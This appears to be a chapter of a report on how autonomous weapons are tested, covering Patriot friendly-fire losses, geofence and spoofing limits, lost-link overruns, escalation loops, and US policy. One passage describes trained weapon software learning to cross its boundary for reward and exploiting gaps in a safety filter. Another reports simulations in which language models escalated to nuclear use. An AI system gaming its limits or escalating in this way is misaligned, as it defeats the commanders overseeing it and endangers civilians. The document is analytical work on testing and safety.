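The clearest public record of misidentification in combat concerns the Patriot, an older American air-defence missile system that shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Crews could hold fire, so the system was not fully autonomous. But its software classified the targets, it operated largely automatically, and its crews had learned to trust it.

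The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into the first loss. On the night of 22 March, a Tornado bomber was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the display showed it coming straight at the battery. The software's criteria were very broad because engineers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado fitted them. The Tornado did not answer the battery's radio request to identify itself as friendly, most likely because its equipment had lost power without warning its crew. The Patriot crew fired, as their rules allowed.

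The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the British inquiry. Hawley (2007) gives less than 10 seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory study of the system's human side. Either way, waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the software would have reclassified it as its path changed. The crew's training had covered generic threats but not focused on false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only partial information about the traffic around them.

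The second loss came on 2 April near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's findings. One battery mistook a Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and reported it to its command centre, which recorded the jet's path as a missile track. A second battery then made the same mistake. Each report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered two missiles fired. Hawley adds that the jet was misclassified as a ballistic missile.

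US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the campaign, and 2 of them (18 percent) hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, gave much the same explanation as the worked example. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every real target. With some 60 Patriot units watching, the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and with that many observations even a very rare error will probably kill someone. The two losses amount to one in every 20,500 sorties. If such errors occurred at random, a test with 1,000 friendly flights would have had only about a 5 percent chance of producing one.

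Earlier tests and exercises had already produced misidentifications. Boese reports in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that a Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice during a joint evaluation in March 2000, and that simulated engagements of friendly forces happened again in an exercise in April 2002. Hawley found that the software had misclassified what it tracked in a series of operational tests. The radio identification system had also performed badly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

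So the Patriot is a poor example of a failure caused by safe testing. Where friendly aircraft were present, the fault appeared without anyone getting hurt, and the Army then failed to act on it. Neither the British summary nor the Defense Science Board's cites range safety as a cause.

The Army assumed that operators would catch the software's errors, but Hawley reports that testers never verified this. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow the wider air traffic had weakened. The tests did not reproduce the operating environment either. Months before the invasion, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) warned in its *Annual Report FY 2002* that the separate services' ranges were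 too limited to test consistently and effectively in a joint environment. Such ranges were poorly suited to testing a battery cut off from its headquarters while many aircraft from other services flew overhead.

The Army rewrote the software and tested it again. According to Hawley, friendly-fire engagements and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in that test. A December 2007 flight test was meant to verify improvements to the classification software, but both targets failed, and the test office recorded a "non-test" in its 2008 entry, *PATRIOT/MEADS CAP*.

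There appears to be no comparably detailed public inquiry into an attack on the wrong target by a weapon that recognises targets with a trained network. This absence is weak evidence of safety, because outsiders can rarely tell after a strike whether a person or the software chose the target, and the armed forces that hold the logs have little reason to publish them.

The February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 120 children, does not provide the missing evidence, because it concerns Palantir's Maven system, which helps staff choose targets, and its cause is disputed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by late November the Pentagon had not released its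 findings.

### Putting the clutter back

Range officers can build a mock town on the empty range, hire people to live in it for a week, park the right vehicles in the streets and fly the weapon's seeker overhead without releasing anything. Each of these measures helps, and they probably suit misidentification better than any other dangerous behaviour, because testers can observe a seeker's errors without firing a weapon.

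A mock town brings back walls, shadows, alleys and vehicles half hidden behind buildings. But developers soon get to know a single town well, and if they recorded training images there, results from tests there belong in the left-hand column of Shaya's table. Testers can guard against this by keeping some sites and recordings secret from the developer, as Liezenga and colleagues could do with their private videos. Even then, a few plywood streets in a desert cannot reproduce the variety of real cities.

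Surrogate vehicles, which stand in for those the weapon would meet in war, serve as the non-targets and some of the targets. Testers can sometimes get real military vehicles. The French and Norwegian recordings include T-62 and T-72 tanks, BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicles and self-propelled howitzers. Testers can also buy scrap cars, burn a few, and park them beside inflatable decoys. But a copy must look right to the weapon's sensor. A lorry with a painted wooden turret may pass for a tank on an ordinary camera, but it lacks the warm engine that a heat-sensing camera would show in a tank, and its radar echo is wrong. The number of vehicles also limits what a test can show. With 20 civilian vehicles on the range, the weapon in the worked example would make one wrong declaration in about 50 trials.

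Testers can put role-players on the range to walk, carry things and get into cars. Each wears a tracker, so testers can compare the software's declarations with where everyone was. But nobody may release a weapon at them, because even an inert munition can kill the person it hits. A test that releases a weapon therefore has to use dummies instead. Role-players are also adults who know they are in an exercise, so they don't run towards a wounded relative or crowd into the back of a military lorry to escape.

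Captive-carry flights come closest to solving the base-rate problem. The weapon stays attached to an aircraft while its seeker runs as it would in an attack. These flights need not stay over a range. If a seeker passed over 100,000 vehicles on ordinary roads, a false-acceptance rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 100 wrong declarations, and engineers could examine every one and would very likely find the delivery van among them.

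Captive carry leaves out the attack. The aircraft flies its planned route whatever the seeker identifies as a target, and it turns away before the last seconds, when a diving munition gets a larger image from a steeper angle and may switch to another object. Shaya's results suggest that recognition in level flight could be a poor guide to recognition in a dive. Testers can cover some of those seconds by releasing an inert munition at a tank parked beside an empty bus. Peacetime roads also differ from wartime ones in having few wrecks, hardly any smoke, and no queues of cars with mattresses tied to the roof.

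Large exercises can combine several of these methods, with real crews, many kinds of aircraft and simulated launches, and they had exposed the Patriot's errors before the war. After the losses, the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) asked for more of them. Its 2005 entry, *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, calls for Patriot testing during joint exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, and for simulators that load the system with realistic types and numbers of targets, "including friendly aircraft". The five flight tests in the same entry all used missile targets. Nine years later, DOT&E's *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)* still listed the joint-exercise testing as unfinished, along with a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target, the kind of weapon the software had mistaken the Tornado for.

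## Pursuit beyond the intended area or time

A weapon that identifies every target correctly can still attack in the wrong place, or long after its commander wanted the attack to end. Developers try to prevent this with limits in the weapon's software. A mission area marks where the weapon may search and attack, a time limit ends the search, and a lost-contact rule determines what the weapon does, such as fly home, if its radio link fails. US policy originally limited only the duration of an engagement but now limits its area too, as Scharre notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). The policy requires a weapon that cannot comply to stop or request input from its operator.

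### Inner and outer limits

On a test range, the range's own geofence and termination system back up the weapon's own limits on area and time. These range systems protect the public during the test but are absent in combat, where containment depends on whether the weapon's own limits work.

Suppose planners draw the mission area right up to the range fence to use all the available space. The munition follows a truck towards the fence and turns back. Either its own software or the range's safety monitor may have turned it, and the flight path would look the same. At 50 metres a second in a 30-degree bank, the munition needs about 440 metres to turn, so the software and the monitor both have to act at roughly the same point, well before the fence. If the monitor acts a moment earlier, the software's limit isn't tested. Only a log of the software's commands after the monitor took control could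 show whether the software would have turned the munition in time.

The range's equipment is also very likely to work. According to Agte and colleagues, US standards require the components of a flight termination system to be 99.9 percent reliable, with 95 percent confidence, so even a weapon with no working limit of its own would almost always end its flight inside the fence.

### The size of the range

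Testers need a large range to separate the two limits. A munition that flies at 50 metres a second for 40 minutes can travel 120 kilometres. If the range allows 20 kilometres of outward flight, it reaches the fence after 400 of its 2,400 seconds. Testers therefore see at most a sixth of the longest straight pursuit, however many flights they make.

This is less serious than it sounds. Testers can check the munition's 40-minute time limit without extra space by having it circle inside the range, and few targets would lead it in a straight line for that long. If a truck drives away at 20 metres a second with a 3-kilometre head start, the munition catches it in 100 seconds. For the chase to last 40 minutes, the truck would need a head start of 72 kilometres. A long overrun is more likely if the munition keeps losing its target and finding another further down the road.

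Planners can also nest the limits, with the mission boundary 15 kilometres out and the range fence at 20. A munition that crosses the mission boundary then takes 100 seconds to reach the fence, and testers can watch the failure without endangering anyone. In practice they get about 90 seconds, because the monitor has to start turning the munition round before it reaches the fence.

Moving the mission boundary inwards gives testers longer to watch a failure but shortens the pursuit that leads up to it, because the two times always add up to 400 seconds. With the boundary at 5 kilometres, the munition would fly outwards for only 100 seconds before reaching it, and testers could then watch an overrun for 300 seconds.

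Nesting the mission boundary inside the range fence still doesn't show how a long overrun ends, because the fence cuts it short. It also shows little about whether the limit holds late in a long flight, when the munition's navigation errors have had time to grow. Testers can cover part of this by letting the munition circle for half an hour before they send it outwards. But if the mission boundary and the range fence depend on the same satellite signals, a false signal can defeat both at once.

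### False positions

An area limit compares the weapon's estimate of its position with a line on a map. If the estimate is wrong, the weapon can pass the check while far outside the area. Jamming drowns out satellite navigation signals, so the weapon must rely on other sensors, such as motion sensors whose errors build up over time. Spoofing supplies false signals. The Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones* describes how spoofing can shift a drone's path gradually enough that the autopilot makes no correction. If a spoofer shifted the munition's apparent position by 5 metres every second, the error would be 2 kilometres after the 400 seconds available on the range, and 12 kilometres after 40 minutes.

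Drones strayed, or appeared to stray, in this way through much of 2026. Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026) lists Ukrainian drones that came down in Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Finland from March onwards. In the most serious case, on 7 May, two drones entered Latvia from Russian airspace and hit a fuel depot 40 kilometres inside the border. They damaged four empty oil tanks and injured nobody (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had deliberately used electronic warfare to divert them from targets in Russia.

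The evidence that electronic warfare sent the drones off course varies from case to case. After the March incidents, a Ukrainian spokesman quoted in European Pravda's *Ukraine apologises for drones entering Baltic states' airspace* (2026) blamed it only "in some cases". The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *The drone shot down in Balvi Municipality* (2026) calls it the most likely reason that another Ukrainian drone, shot down on 14 August, was in Latvia. Cole's *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (2026) reports that the military could not identify the origin of a drone that briefly crossed into Latvia on 27 November. The German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung points out that relatively few of the hundreds of drones Ukraine launched towards north-western Russia have strayed.

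These drones were probably not autonomous weapons. Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian armed forces' centre for autonomous systems, suggested on 22 May that the drones search for preprogrammed targets and might have struck tanks that looked like the ones in Russia. But in an interview broadcast on 21 May, Latvia's foreign minister told Schifrin and Kopelev of PBS that the two drones investigators examined were not the kind that choose their own targets. The minister gave no details because they are classified.

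Kairišs's explanation still describes a plausible fault. An oil tank in Latvia can look just like one in Russia, so even perfect recognition software would accept it as a target. Only the drone's position distinguishes a permitted target from a forbidden one, so spoofing its position reading removes the only check that could have prevented the attack.

### Lost contact

The best-documented overrun during a test involved the MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned US Navy helicopter. On 2 August 2010 it was supposed to fly a preprogrammed route over Webster Field in Maryland, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. About 75 minutes after take-off, the operators lost contact with it. Its software should then have brought it back to base, FlightGlobal (2010) reported, but it flew 23 miles (37 kilometres) north-west and entered restricted airspace near Washington. The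 operators then switched to another ground station, regained control and landed it.

The Navy blamed a "software anomaly". The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), citing Aviation Week, gives a more specific cause. The helicopter apparently received a command just as it was about to start its lost-contact routine, and abandoned the routine. The Fire Scout fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006, but ordinary flying is slow to reveal a fault that depends on two events happening so close together.

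Testers saw so much of this overrun because nothing turned the helicopter round until the operators regained control. A working fence would have kept it out of the restricted airspace, and testers would have recorded less of the overrun. They would probably still have seen the fault, because the helicopter was already flying the wrong way when it should have been returning home.

The Navy later demonstrated its operator warning based on TACE's boundary checks, also at Webster Field, and Lutz and colleagues report that the warning worked well. It would have been of limited use in 2010, because the operators could not steer the helicopter until the link was restored.

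A similar failure has happened in a war zone. The Register describes an MQ-9 Reaper, an armed US drone, that failed to follow its safety procedures over Afghanistan. Its operators could not regain control, and a US fighter shot it down to stop it from crossing the border.

### Moving targets and handovers

A moving target can lead a weapon out of its intended area if the software checks the boundary only when it selects a target. A truck inside the area would pass the check, and the munition would then follow it across the boundary. To prevent this, the software has to check both the munition's position and its predicted point of impact throughout the pursuit.

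Handing a target from one vehicle to another can extend a mission in time as well as space. Suppose each drone is limited to 40 minutes, and one passes its target to a newly launched drone after 35. If the limit applies to each drone separately, the attack can last 75 minutes without either drone exceeding it.

The US Air Force tested target sharing in a programme called Golden Horde, which added radios and cooperative software to small glide bombs. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first-ever collaborative weapon technologies* describes the first flight, in December 2020. An F-16 released two bombs, which established contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer. Under rules planners had loaded beforehand, the jammer was not the most important target, so the bombs' software jointly picked two others. But someone had loaded the wrong software, so the new guidance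 commands never reached the navigation system and both bombs hit a preset fail-safe point instead.

Neither bomb overran its limits, and the flight is good evidence that the fallback worked in this situation. It did little to test limits on pursuit, because the bombs never steered towards the targets they had chosen. A default aim point protects against missing commands but not wrong ones. If a faulty command had reached the navigation system, the bombs might have followed it.

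For the second flight, in February 2021, engineers corrected the software and tested it on real weapon hardware connected to a simulation. *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration* reports that four bombs then divided up their targets and struck them at coordinated times. On the third flight, in May, a ground station sent six bombs a new target while they were in the air, according to *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021). Neither account mentions testing the limit directly by sending the bombs a target outside the permitted area to see whether they would reject it. The laboratory classes these weapons as semi-autonomous, and a glide bomb has no engine, so it could not chase a target for 40 minutes.

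### Goals that ignore the limit

Software trained by reinforcement learning can learn to cross a boundary because crossing earns a higher reward. Suppose a developer awards 100 points for hitting a target and deducts 1 point for every second outside the mission area. A 60-second excursion that ends in a hit earns 40 points, while staying inside and hitting nothing earns none. Training will then push the software to leave the area. Hamilton and colleagues' docking controllers broke their speed limits for much the same reason.

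There appears to be no public case of a weapon going beyond its intended area for this reason. A widely repeated story about a rogue US Air Force drone that targeted humans was a thought experiment, as Demarest reported in *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023).

Developers can reduce the risk by enforcing the boundary with a separate safety filter that stays on in combat, but the weapon may still learn in training to exploit any gap in the filter. For example, a filter that checked only the munition's current position would let it fly straight at the boundary until it was too close to turn without crossing.

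### What present ranges can test

Moving targets are the easiest of these causes to test. Testers can drive a remote-controlled truck across a nested boundary and see whether the munition follows. They can also test handovers by setting each vehicle's timer to a few minutes instead of 40 and checking whether the total exceeds what the commander allowed. Trained software needs far more trials than testers can fly at a range, so developers have to look for bad incentives mainly in simulation and use flights to check individual cases.

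Lost contact is harder to test because losing the safety link can end the flight. If testers cut every link, the flight may end before the weapon's lost-contact rule takes effect. They can avoid this by cutting the link that carries the weapon's orders and keeping the safety link. Finding a fault like the Fire Scout's requires bench tests, in which engineers send each command at thousands of slightly different moments around the loss of contact. Airspace limits the flight test that follows, because a weapon that flies the wrong way may soon be among airliners.

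False positions are the hardest to test realistically in the open air. Golden Horde shows that a range can include a GPS jammer, but strong jamming or spoofing can also disrupt navigation for aircraft and phones outside the range, so testers have to limit its power and duration. Jamming or spoofing may also affect the safety equipment, because newer onboard termination units rely partly on satellite navigation. Testers can instead feed false coordinates straight into the weapon's navigation software and track its true position by radar. That shows what the weapon does once deceived, but it bypasses the antenna and receiver, which might have detected the deception.

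The jamming used in a test also has to resemble the enemy's. Kairišs's centre hosts a NATO range in Latvia for testing defences against drones. UK Defence Journal reports that more than 90 percent of the electronic warfare products in the range's first round of tests failed against heavily modified battlefield drones, and that many of the companies had designed their products for commercial drones. A weapon that stays on course when tested against such products may still be thrown off course by jamming on a battlefield.

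Range size still limits tests of long pursuits. Even with onboard termination units, a test needs empty land and closed airspace along the whole route. Ranges over the sea have more empty space and closed airspace, so a munition could fly most of its 120 kilometres there, but it would have no roads or trucks to follow.

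## Escalation when no real enemy responds

Escalation requires an opponent who responds, unlike an attack on the wrong target or outside the permitted area. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) describes escalation as a process in which each side responds to what it thinks the other has just done. The fighting may become more intense or spread to new places.

A test range has no real enemy. Remote-controlled targets follow a script, or crews from the same armed forces play the enemy and go home unharmed. No government loses face when a target truck burns. Safety rules explain only part of this, because a range without them would still have no enemy government.

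### A loop that neither side's tests show

In this invented example, two sides, Blue and Red, have automatic defences that fire back with 1.2 times the force they last received. Blue fires 10 units, Red fires back 12, and Blue then fires 14.4. Each pair of replies multiplies the force by 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, so after five pairs it is about six times its starting level (1.44⁵ ≈ 6.2).

Suppose Blue's testers try their system against a scripted target that fires 10 units, and the system fires 12 in return. They repeat the test fifty times and get 12 every time, because the target is not programmed to react to the system's fire. Red's testers get the same result on their own range. Both teams can truthfully report a firm and predictable response, but neither has recorded the sixfold growth.

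The outcome also depends on whom Blue meets:

| Blue's reply | Red's reply | Growth per round | Exchange after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 1.44 | 6.2 times the start |
| 1.2 times | 1.0 times | 1.20 | 2.5 times the start |
| 1.2 times | 0.8 times | 0.96 | 0.8 times the start |

Blue's system is identical in every row, so nobody can call it escalatory or safe by examining it alone.

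Scripted tests are still useful here because they let testers measure how Blue replies to many levels of force. Testers could cap Blue's reply at 0.8 times the force it receives and check the cap on a range. That cap would stop the exchange from growing against any opponent that answers with less than 1.25 times the force it receives. But testers can't measure how Red will reply, because Red keeps that secret and may change it overnight. Real opponents don't have a fixed multiplier either. A government may tolerate nine attacks and respond massively to the tenth, perhaps somewhere else.

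### How a small clash might grow

Speed is the most discussed danger. In the example, the sixfold growth takes ten seconds if each reply takes a second, but people have ten days to stop it if each reply needs a day of meetings. The think tank CNAS (2021) warns that people might lose control of escalation if combat outpaces them, and that wars could become harder to end.

Misread signals could also start an exchange of fire. A captain might switch off a ship's targeting radar to ease tensions, and the other side's software might classify the silent ship as preparing an ambush. RAND, a US research institute, expects machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrent signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

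The loss of a machine can lead to attacks on people. An attacker may think shooting down an uncrewed aircraft carries little risk, but the aircraft's owner may respond by attacking a crewed target.

Commanders may also trust a system too much or misread what it is doing. *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, describes a hypothetical case in which software reports Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land that connects Poland to the Baltic states, and offers several responses. The commander has only minutes to decide and no time to check the report, so may simply follow the software. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 was under similar time pressure. If the aircraft had belonged to a neutral country, the error could have started a crisis.

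### The stock market comparison

Writers who worry about speed usually point to the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of US shares fell about 9 percent, mostly within minutes, and then regained much of the loss. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, one firm's program sold about 35,000 stock-index futures contracts in 13 minutes. Other firms' programs traded rapidly among themselves and amplified the fall. Then the exchange's computers paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and prices began to recover, even though the first firm's program kept selling, uncorrected, for several more minutes. This suggests that the trouble lay largely in how the programs interacted.

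The military version of a flash crash is a "flash war", in which automated weapons set each other off faster than anyone can intervene. Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) points out that battlefields have no circuit breakers, which is the main weakness of the comparison. Within weeks of the 2010 flash crash, US regulators approved a rule that halts trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moves 10 percent within five minutes, as CNNMoney (2010) reported. An exchange can impose a halt on every trader at once, but nobody has that authority over two armies.

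The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law article proposes a treaty that would build a circuit breaker into every side's weapons, pausing them when some measure of escalation, such as the number of combatants or fronts, rose too fast. The article concedes that an aggressor might take what it wanted while staying below the trigger. Each side would also have to believe that the enemy's weapons had paused.

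The comparison with automated trading also overstates the danger in one respect. A trading program can place a new order in a fraction of a second, but a munition flying at 50 metres a second needs more than 13 minutes to cover 40 kilometres, and a launcher with eight missiles soon runs out. The comparison suits cyberattacks, jamming and missile defence better than loitering munitions. But it understates how long the damage can last, since share prices recovered the same afternoon and a sunken ship is lost for good.

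### RAND's game with thinking machines

The best-known attempt to play out such a conflict is the wargame in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). It set China against the United States, Japan and South Korea in a future where all four have AI and autonomous systems. An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the moves.

In the game, China's AI directed one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. They responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China then launched a full-scale missile attack on their fleets, which withdrew out of range. The game stopped there,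 but the American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

Yuna Wong, who led the study, recalls in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the first deaths "really raised the temperature". RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The Sasakawa article puts more weight on the confusing blockade and on how easy it felt to attack uncrewed machines. We can't tell from a single game which mattered most. Autonomy also didn't always lead to escalation. China just watched when Japan and the United States set their warships' missile defences to fully autonomous during an exercise.

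The systems in the game were imaginary, so their behaviour reflects what the designers and players expected of such machines. The game shows that informed people can escalate from an odd blockade to a missile attack in a few plausible steps.

### Language models in simulated crises

In a later study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of one language model ran eight fictional nations for 14 turns. Each turn, the copies chose from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times. They scored every action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

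All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over a whole simulation. In the scenario with no initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. In some runs, the score jumped by more than half in one turn, and the team found no predictable pattern in these jumps. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 percent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in that scenario, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. These models are now outdated. Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept because different instructions could have made the models more or less aggressive. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) examines how to restrain such models.

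Newer models showed no more restraint in a harsher game. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Both players moved at the same time, each announcing an intention and then choosing an action that could differ from it. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, and opponents backed down after only a quarter of the nuclear moves.

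Payne's results also show how much escalation depends on which models play each other. In a scenario about defending an alliance, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear threats and posturing. When it played Claude in the same scenario, the game passed the threshold for tactical nuclear use. The game between Claude and Gemini went further, to threats of strategic nuclear attack. There was only one game per pairing, so chance may explain some of the difference. But a tester who had seen only the first game would have had no warning of the escalation in the others.

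Deadlines mattered as well. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. (The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the two effects.)

Players went to all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, and the game's accident rule changed its choice to all-out nuclear war. The rule occasionally made a player's move more violent, and only that player was told it was an accident. This is a fair model of a malfunctioning weapon, because the enemy sees what the weapon does but not whether it was intended. But Payne set how often the accidents happened, so GPT-5.2's two cases are not evidence of how often real malfunctions would start a nuclear war.

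No people played Payne's game, so it can't show whether officials would have done better. Payne cites an earlier comparison in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The script for that comparison included an autonomous weapon that misfires in fully automatic mode and causes Chinese casualties. Because the misfire was scripted, the comparison could test how people and models respond to such an accident, but not how likely one is.

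The models in these studies made the choices of a national leader, and none of the studies tested a weapon. A loitering munition chooses between vehicles in a camera image and cannot threaten or negotiate. The results are relevant to commanders who take advice from a language model. Rivera and colleagues think models are more likely to be used for advice than to act independently, and that this seems safer, but they warn that people who follow the advice with little thought would in effect let the model decide.

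### When the loss is only a machine

Uncrewed weapons might also calm a crisis, because nobody dies when one is lost. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran shot down a US Navy drone in 2019, the United States answered with a cyberattack instead of an air strike.

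Lin-Greenberg tested this idea with 28 people who had military experience. They formed seven teams, each of which had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft. Three teams read that the attack had killed the aircraft's crew of four. The other four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes. None of the teams that lost a drone did, and one concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator."

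Seven teams is a small sample, but the teams were assigned at random. If the type of aircraft made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams that wanted strikes were the same three that lost a crew. A survey of 158 US military officers also found that they favoured a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was rescued.

This is better evidence than anything on the other side of the argument, but it covers only part of the escalation loop. Nobody played the enemy, so no team had to respond to an enemy's reaction to its plan. The drone was also remotely piloted and unarmed, and it was the one attacked. The experiment cannot show how a country would respond if an autonomous weapon killed its soldiers by mistake.

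Restraint may also invite more attacks. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players who expect a muted response may be more willing to shoot down drones, much as China was in RAND's game. If losing a drone is a quarter as likely to bring retaliation as losing a crewed aircraft, but opponents shoot down five times as many drones as they would crewed aircraft, total retaliation will be 25 percent higher.

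According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation article, RAND judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines face the danger, and most likely in the reverse case. An autonomous weapon should lower the risk of escalation by taking the crew out of danger, but may raise it by taking a person out of the decision.

### What such games can support

Games are good at revealing possibilities that planners have not considered. Wong quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that nobody, however intelligent, can list the things that have not occurred to them. Few planners would have listed an ally's confusion about why the enemy was blockading one port as a hazard of autonomous systems before it came up in a game.

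Wargames are a poor way to estimate probabilities. War on the Rocks notes that they usually have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, and that they bias players towards action. Payne's 95 percent therefore describes 21 games with artificial rules for winning, and should not be read as a real-world probability. It would be just as wrong to clear a weapon because a few games with it did not escalate.

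Testers can use the wargames to decide what to try on a range. Based on RAND's wargame, they might station a lone ship off a mock port to see how the weapon's software interprets it, or script the loss of several friendly drones to see whether the weapon responds with more force. They could also let two autonomous systems fight with simulated weapons, which would expose an escalation loop between those two. But the testers would still have built or guessed at the opponent, and someone would have to validate it against a real enemy that has good reason to hide how its weapons respond.

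## What US policy and international law require tests to show

A safe test range lacks crowded streets, room for a long pursuit and an enemy who reacts. Whether these gaps should keep a weapon out of service depends on what the rules require tests to show. The main US rules are Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite, and the federal statutes on operational testing, which only Congress can change. International law adds a legal review of each new weapon. The rules written for autonomous weapons do not specify what should happen when a safety precaution prevents a realistic test.

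### What Directive 3000.09 asks of a test

The 2023 version of the Department of Defense directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not to mines, cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles. Developers must put each weapon through "realistic" developmental and operational tests, whichever purchasing route the programme takes. Together with training and doctrine, the tests must provide sufficient confidence that the weapon will:

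- work as anticipated in realistic operational environments, against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures;
- finish each engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend, or else break it off or get further input from the operator;
- be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

The directive defines failure broadly. Its list of causes includes jamming, spoofing, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". A munition that dives on an inflatable decoy has therefore failed, even if every component worked as intended and the enemy caused the error.

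The directive's glossary explains "minimise" as making unintended engagements rare and limited enough to be acceptable while the weapon still carries out its mission. It adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach by never attacking. The directive gives no figure for acceptable risk, and assigns an under secretary to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. A tester could not tell from the directive alone whether a munition should pass if one in ten of its target declarations is wrong.

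Testing must also include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour nobody designed that arises when parts of a system interact with each other or their surroundings. One example is the attack that runs too long because drones hand over the target, each staying within its own time limit. Because the directive requires only analysis, a team could arguably comply by studying logs and simulations without provoking such behaviour in flight. Flights may also provide little to analyse, since a safety monitor tends to intervene just as the behaviour begins.

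Test plans must meet a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement", so the evidence must be stronger when the consequences could be worse. Safety officers also consider those consequences when deciding which tests to allow. A weapon that might kill forty people on a bus needs better evidence than one that might wreck an empty lorry, but a range commander will usually let testers gather less of that evidence in live tests.

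### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The Department of Defense issued the first version of the directive in 2012. The two versions differ on several points that affect testing.

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| What tests, training and doctrine will do | "ensure" that the weapon works as anticipated | "provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Adversaries | Adaptive | Adaptive, and taking "realistic and practicable countermeasures" |
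| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| Emergent behaviour | Analyse what complex environments cause | Analyse it, with no cause specified |
| Senior officials' task | "Ensure" that conditions are met | "Verify" that they are met |
| Urgent-need waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception |

No finite number of tests can ensure that a weapon will work in every situation, so testers could not meet the standard in the 2012 wording. "Sufficient confidence" is a more honest standard because it describes the state of the evidence. But someone has to decide how much confidence is sufficient, and an official under pressure to field a weapon can accept too little.

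The drafters probably did not mean to weaken the policy. The purpose given in the chapter on testing is still "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. An official quoted by the Department of Defense called the update "a clarification, not a major change". Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, described "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" to reporters, according to Breaking Defense. Still, the 2023 wording makes it easier for an official to justify approving a weapon despite gaps in its testing.

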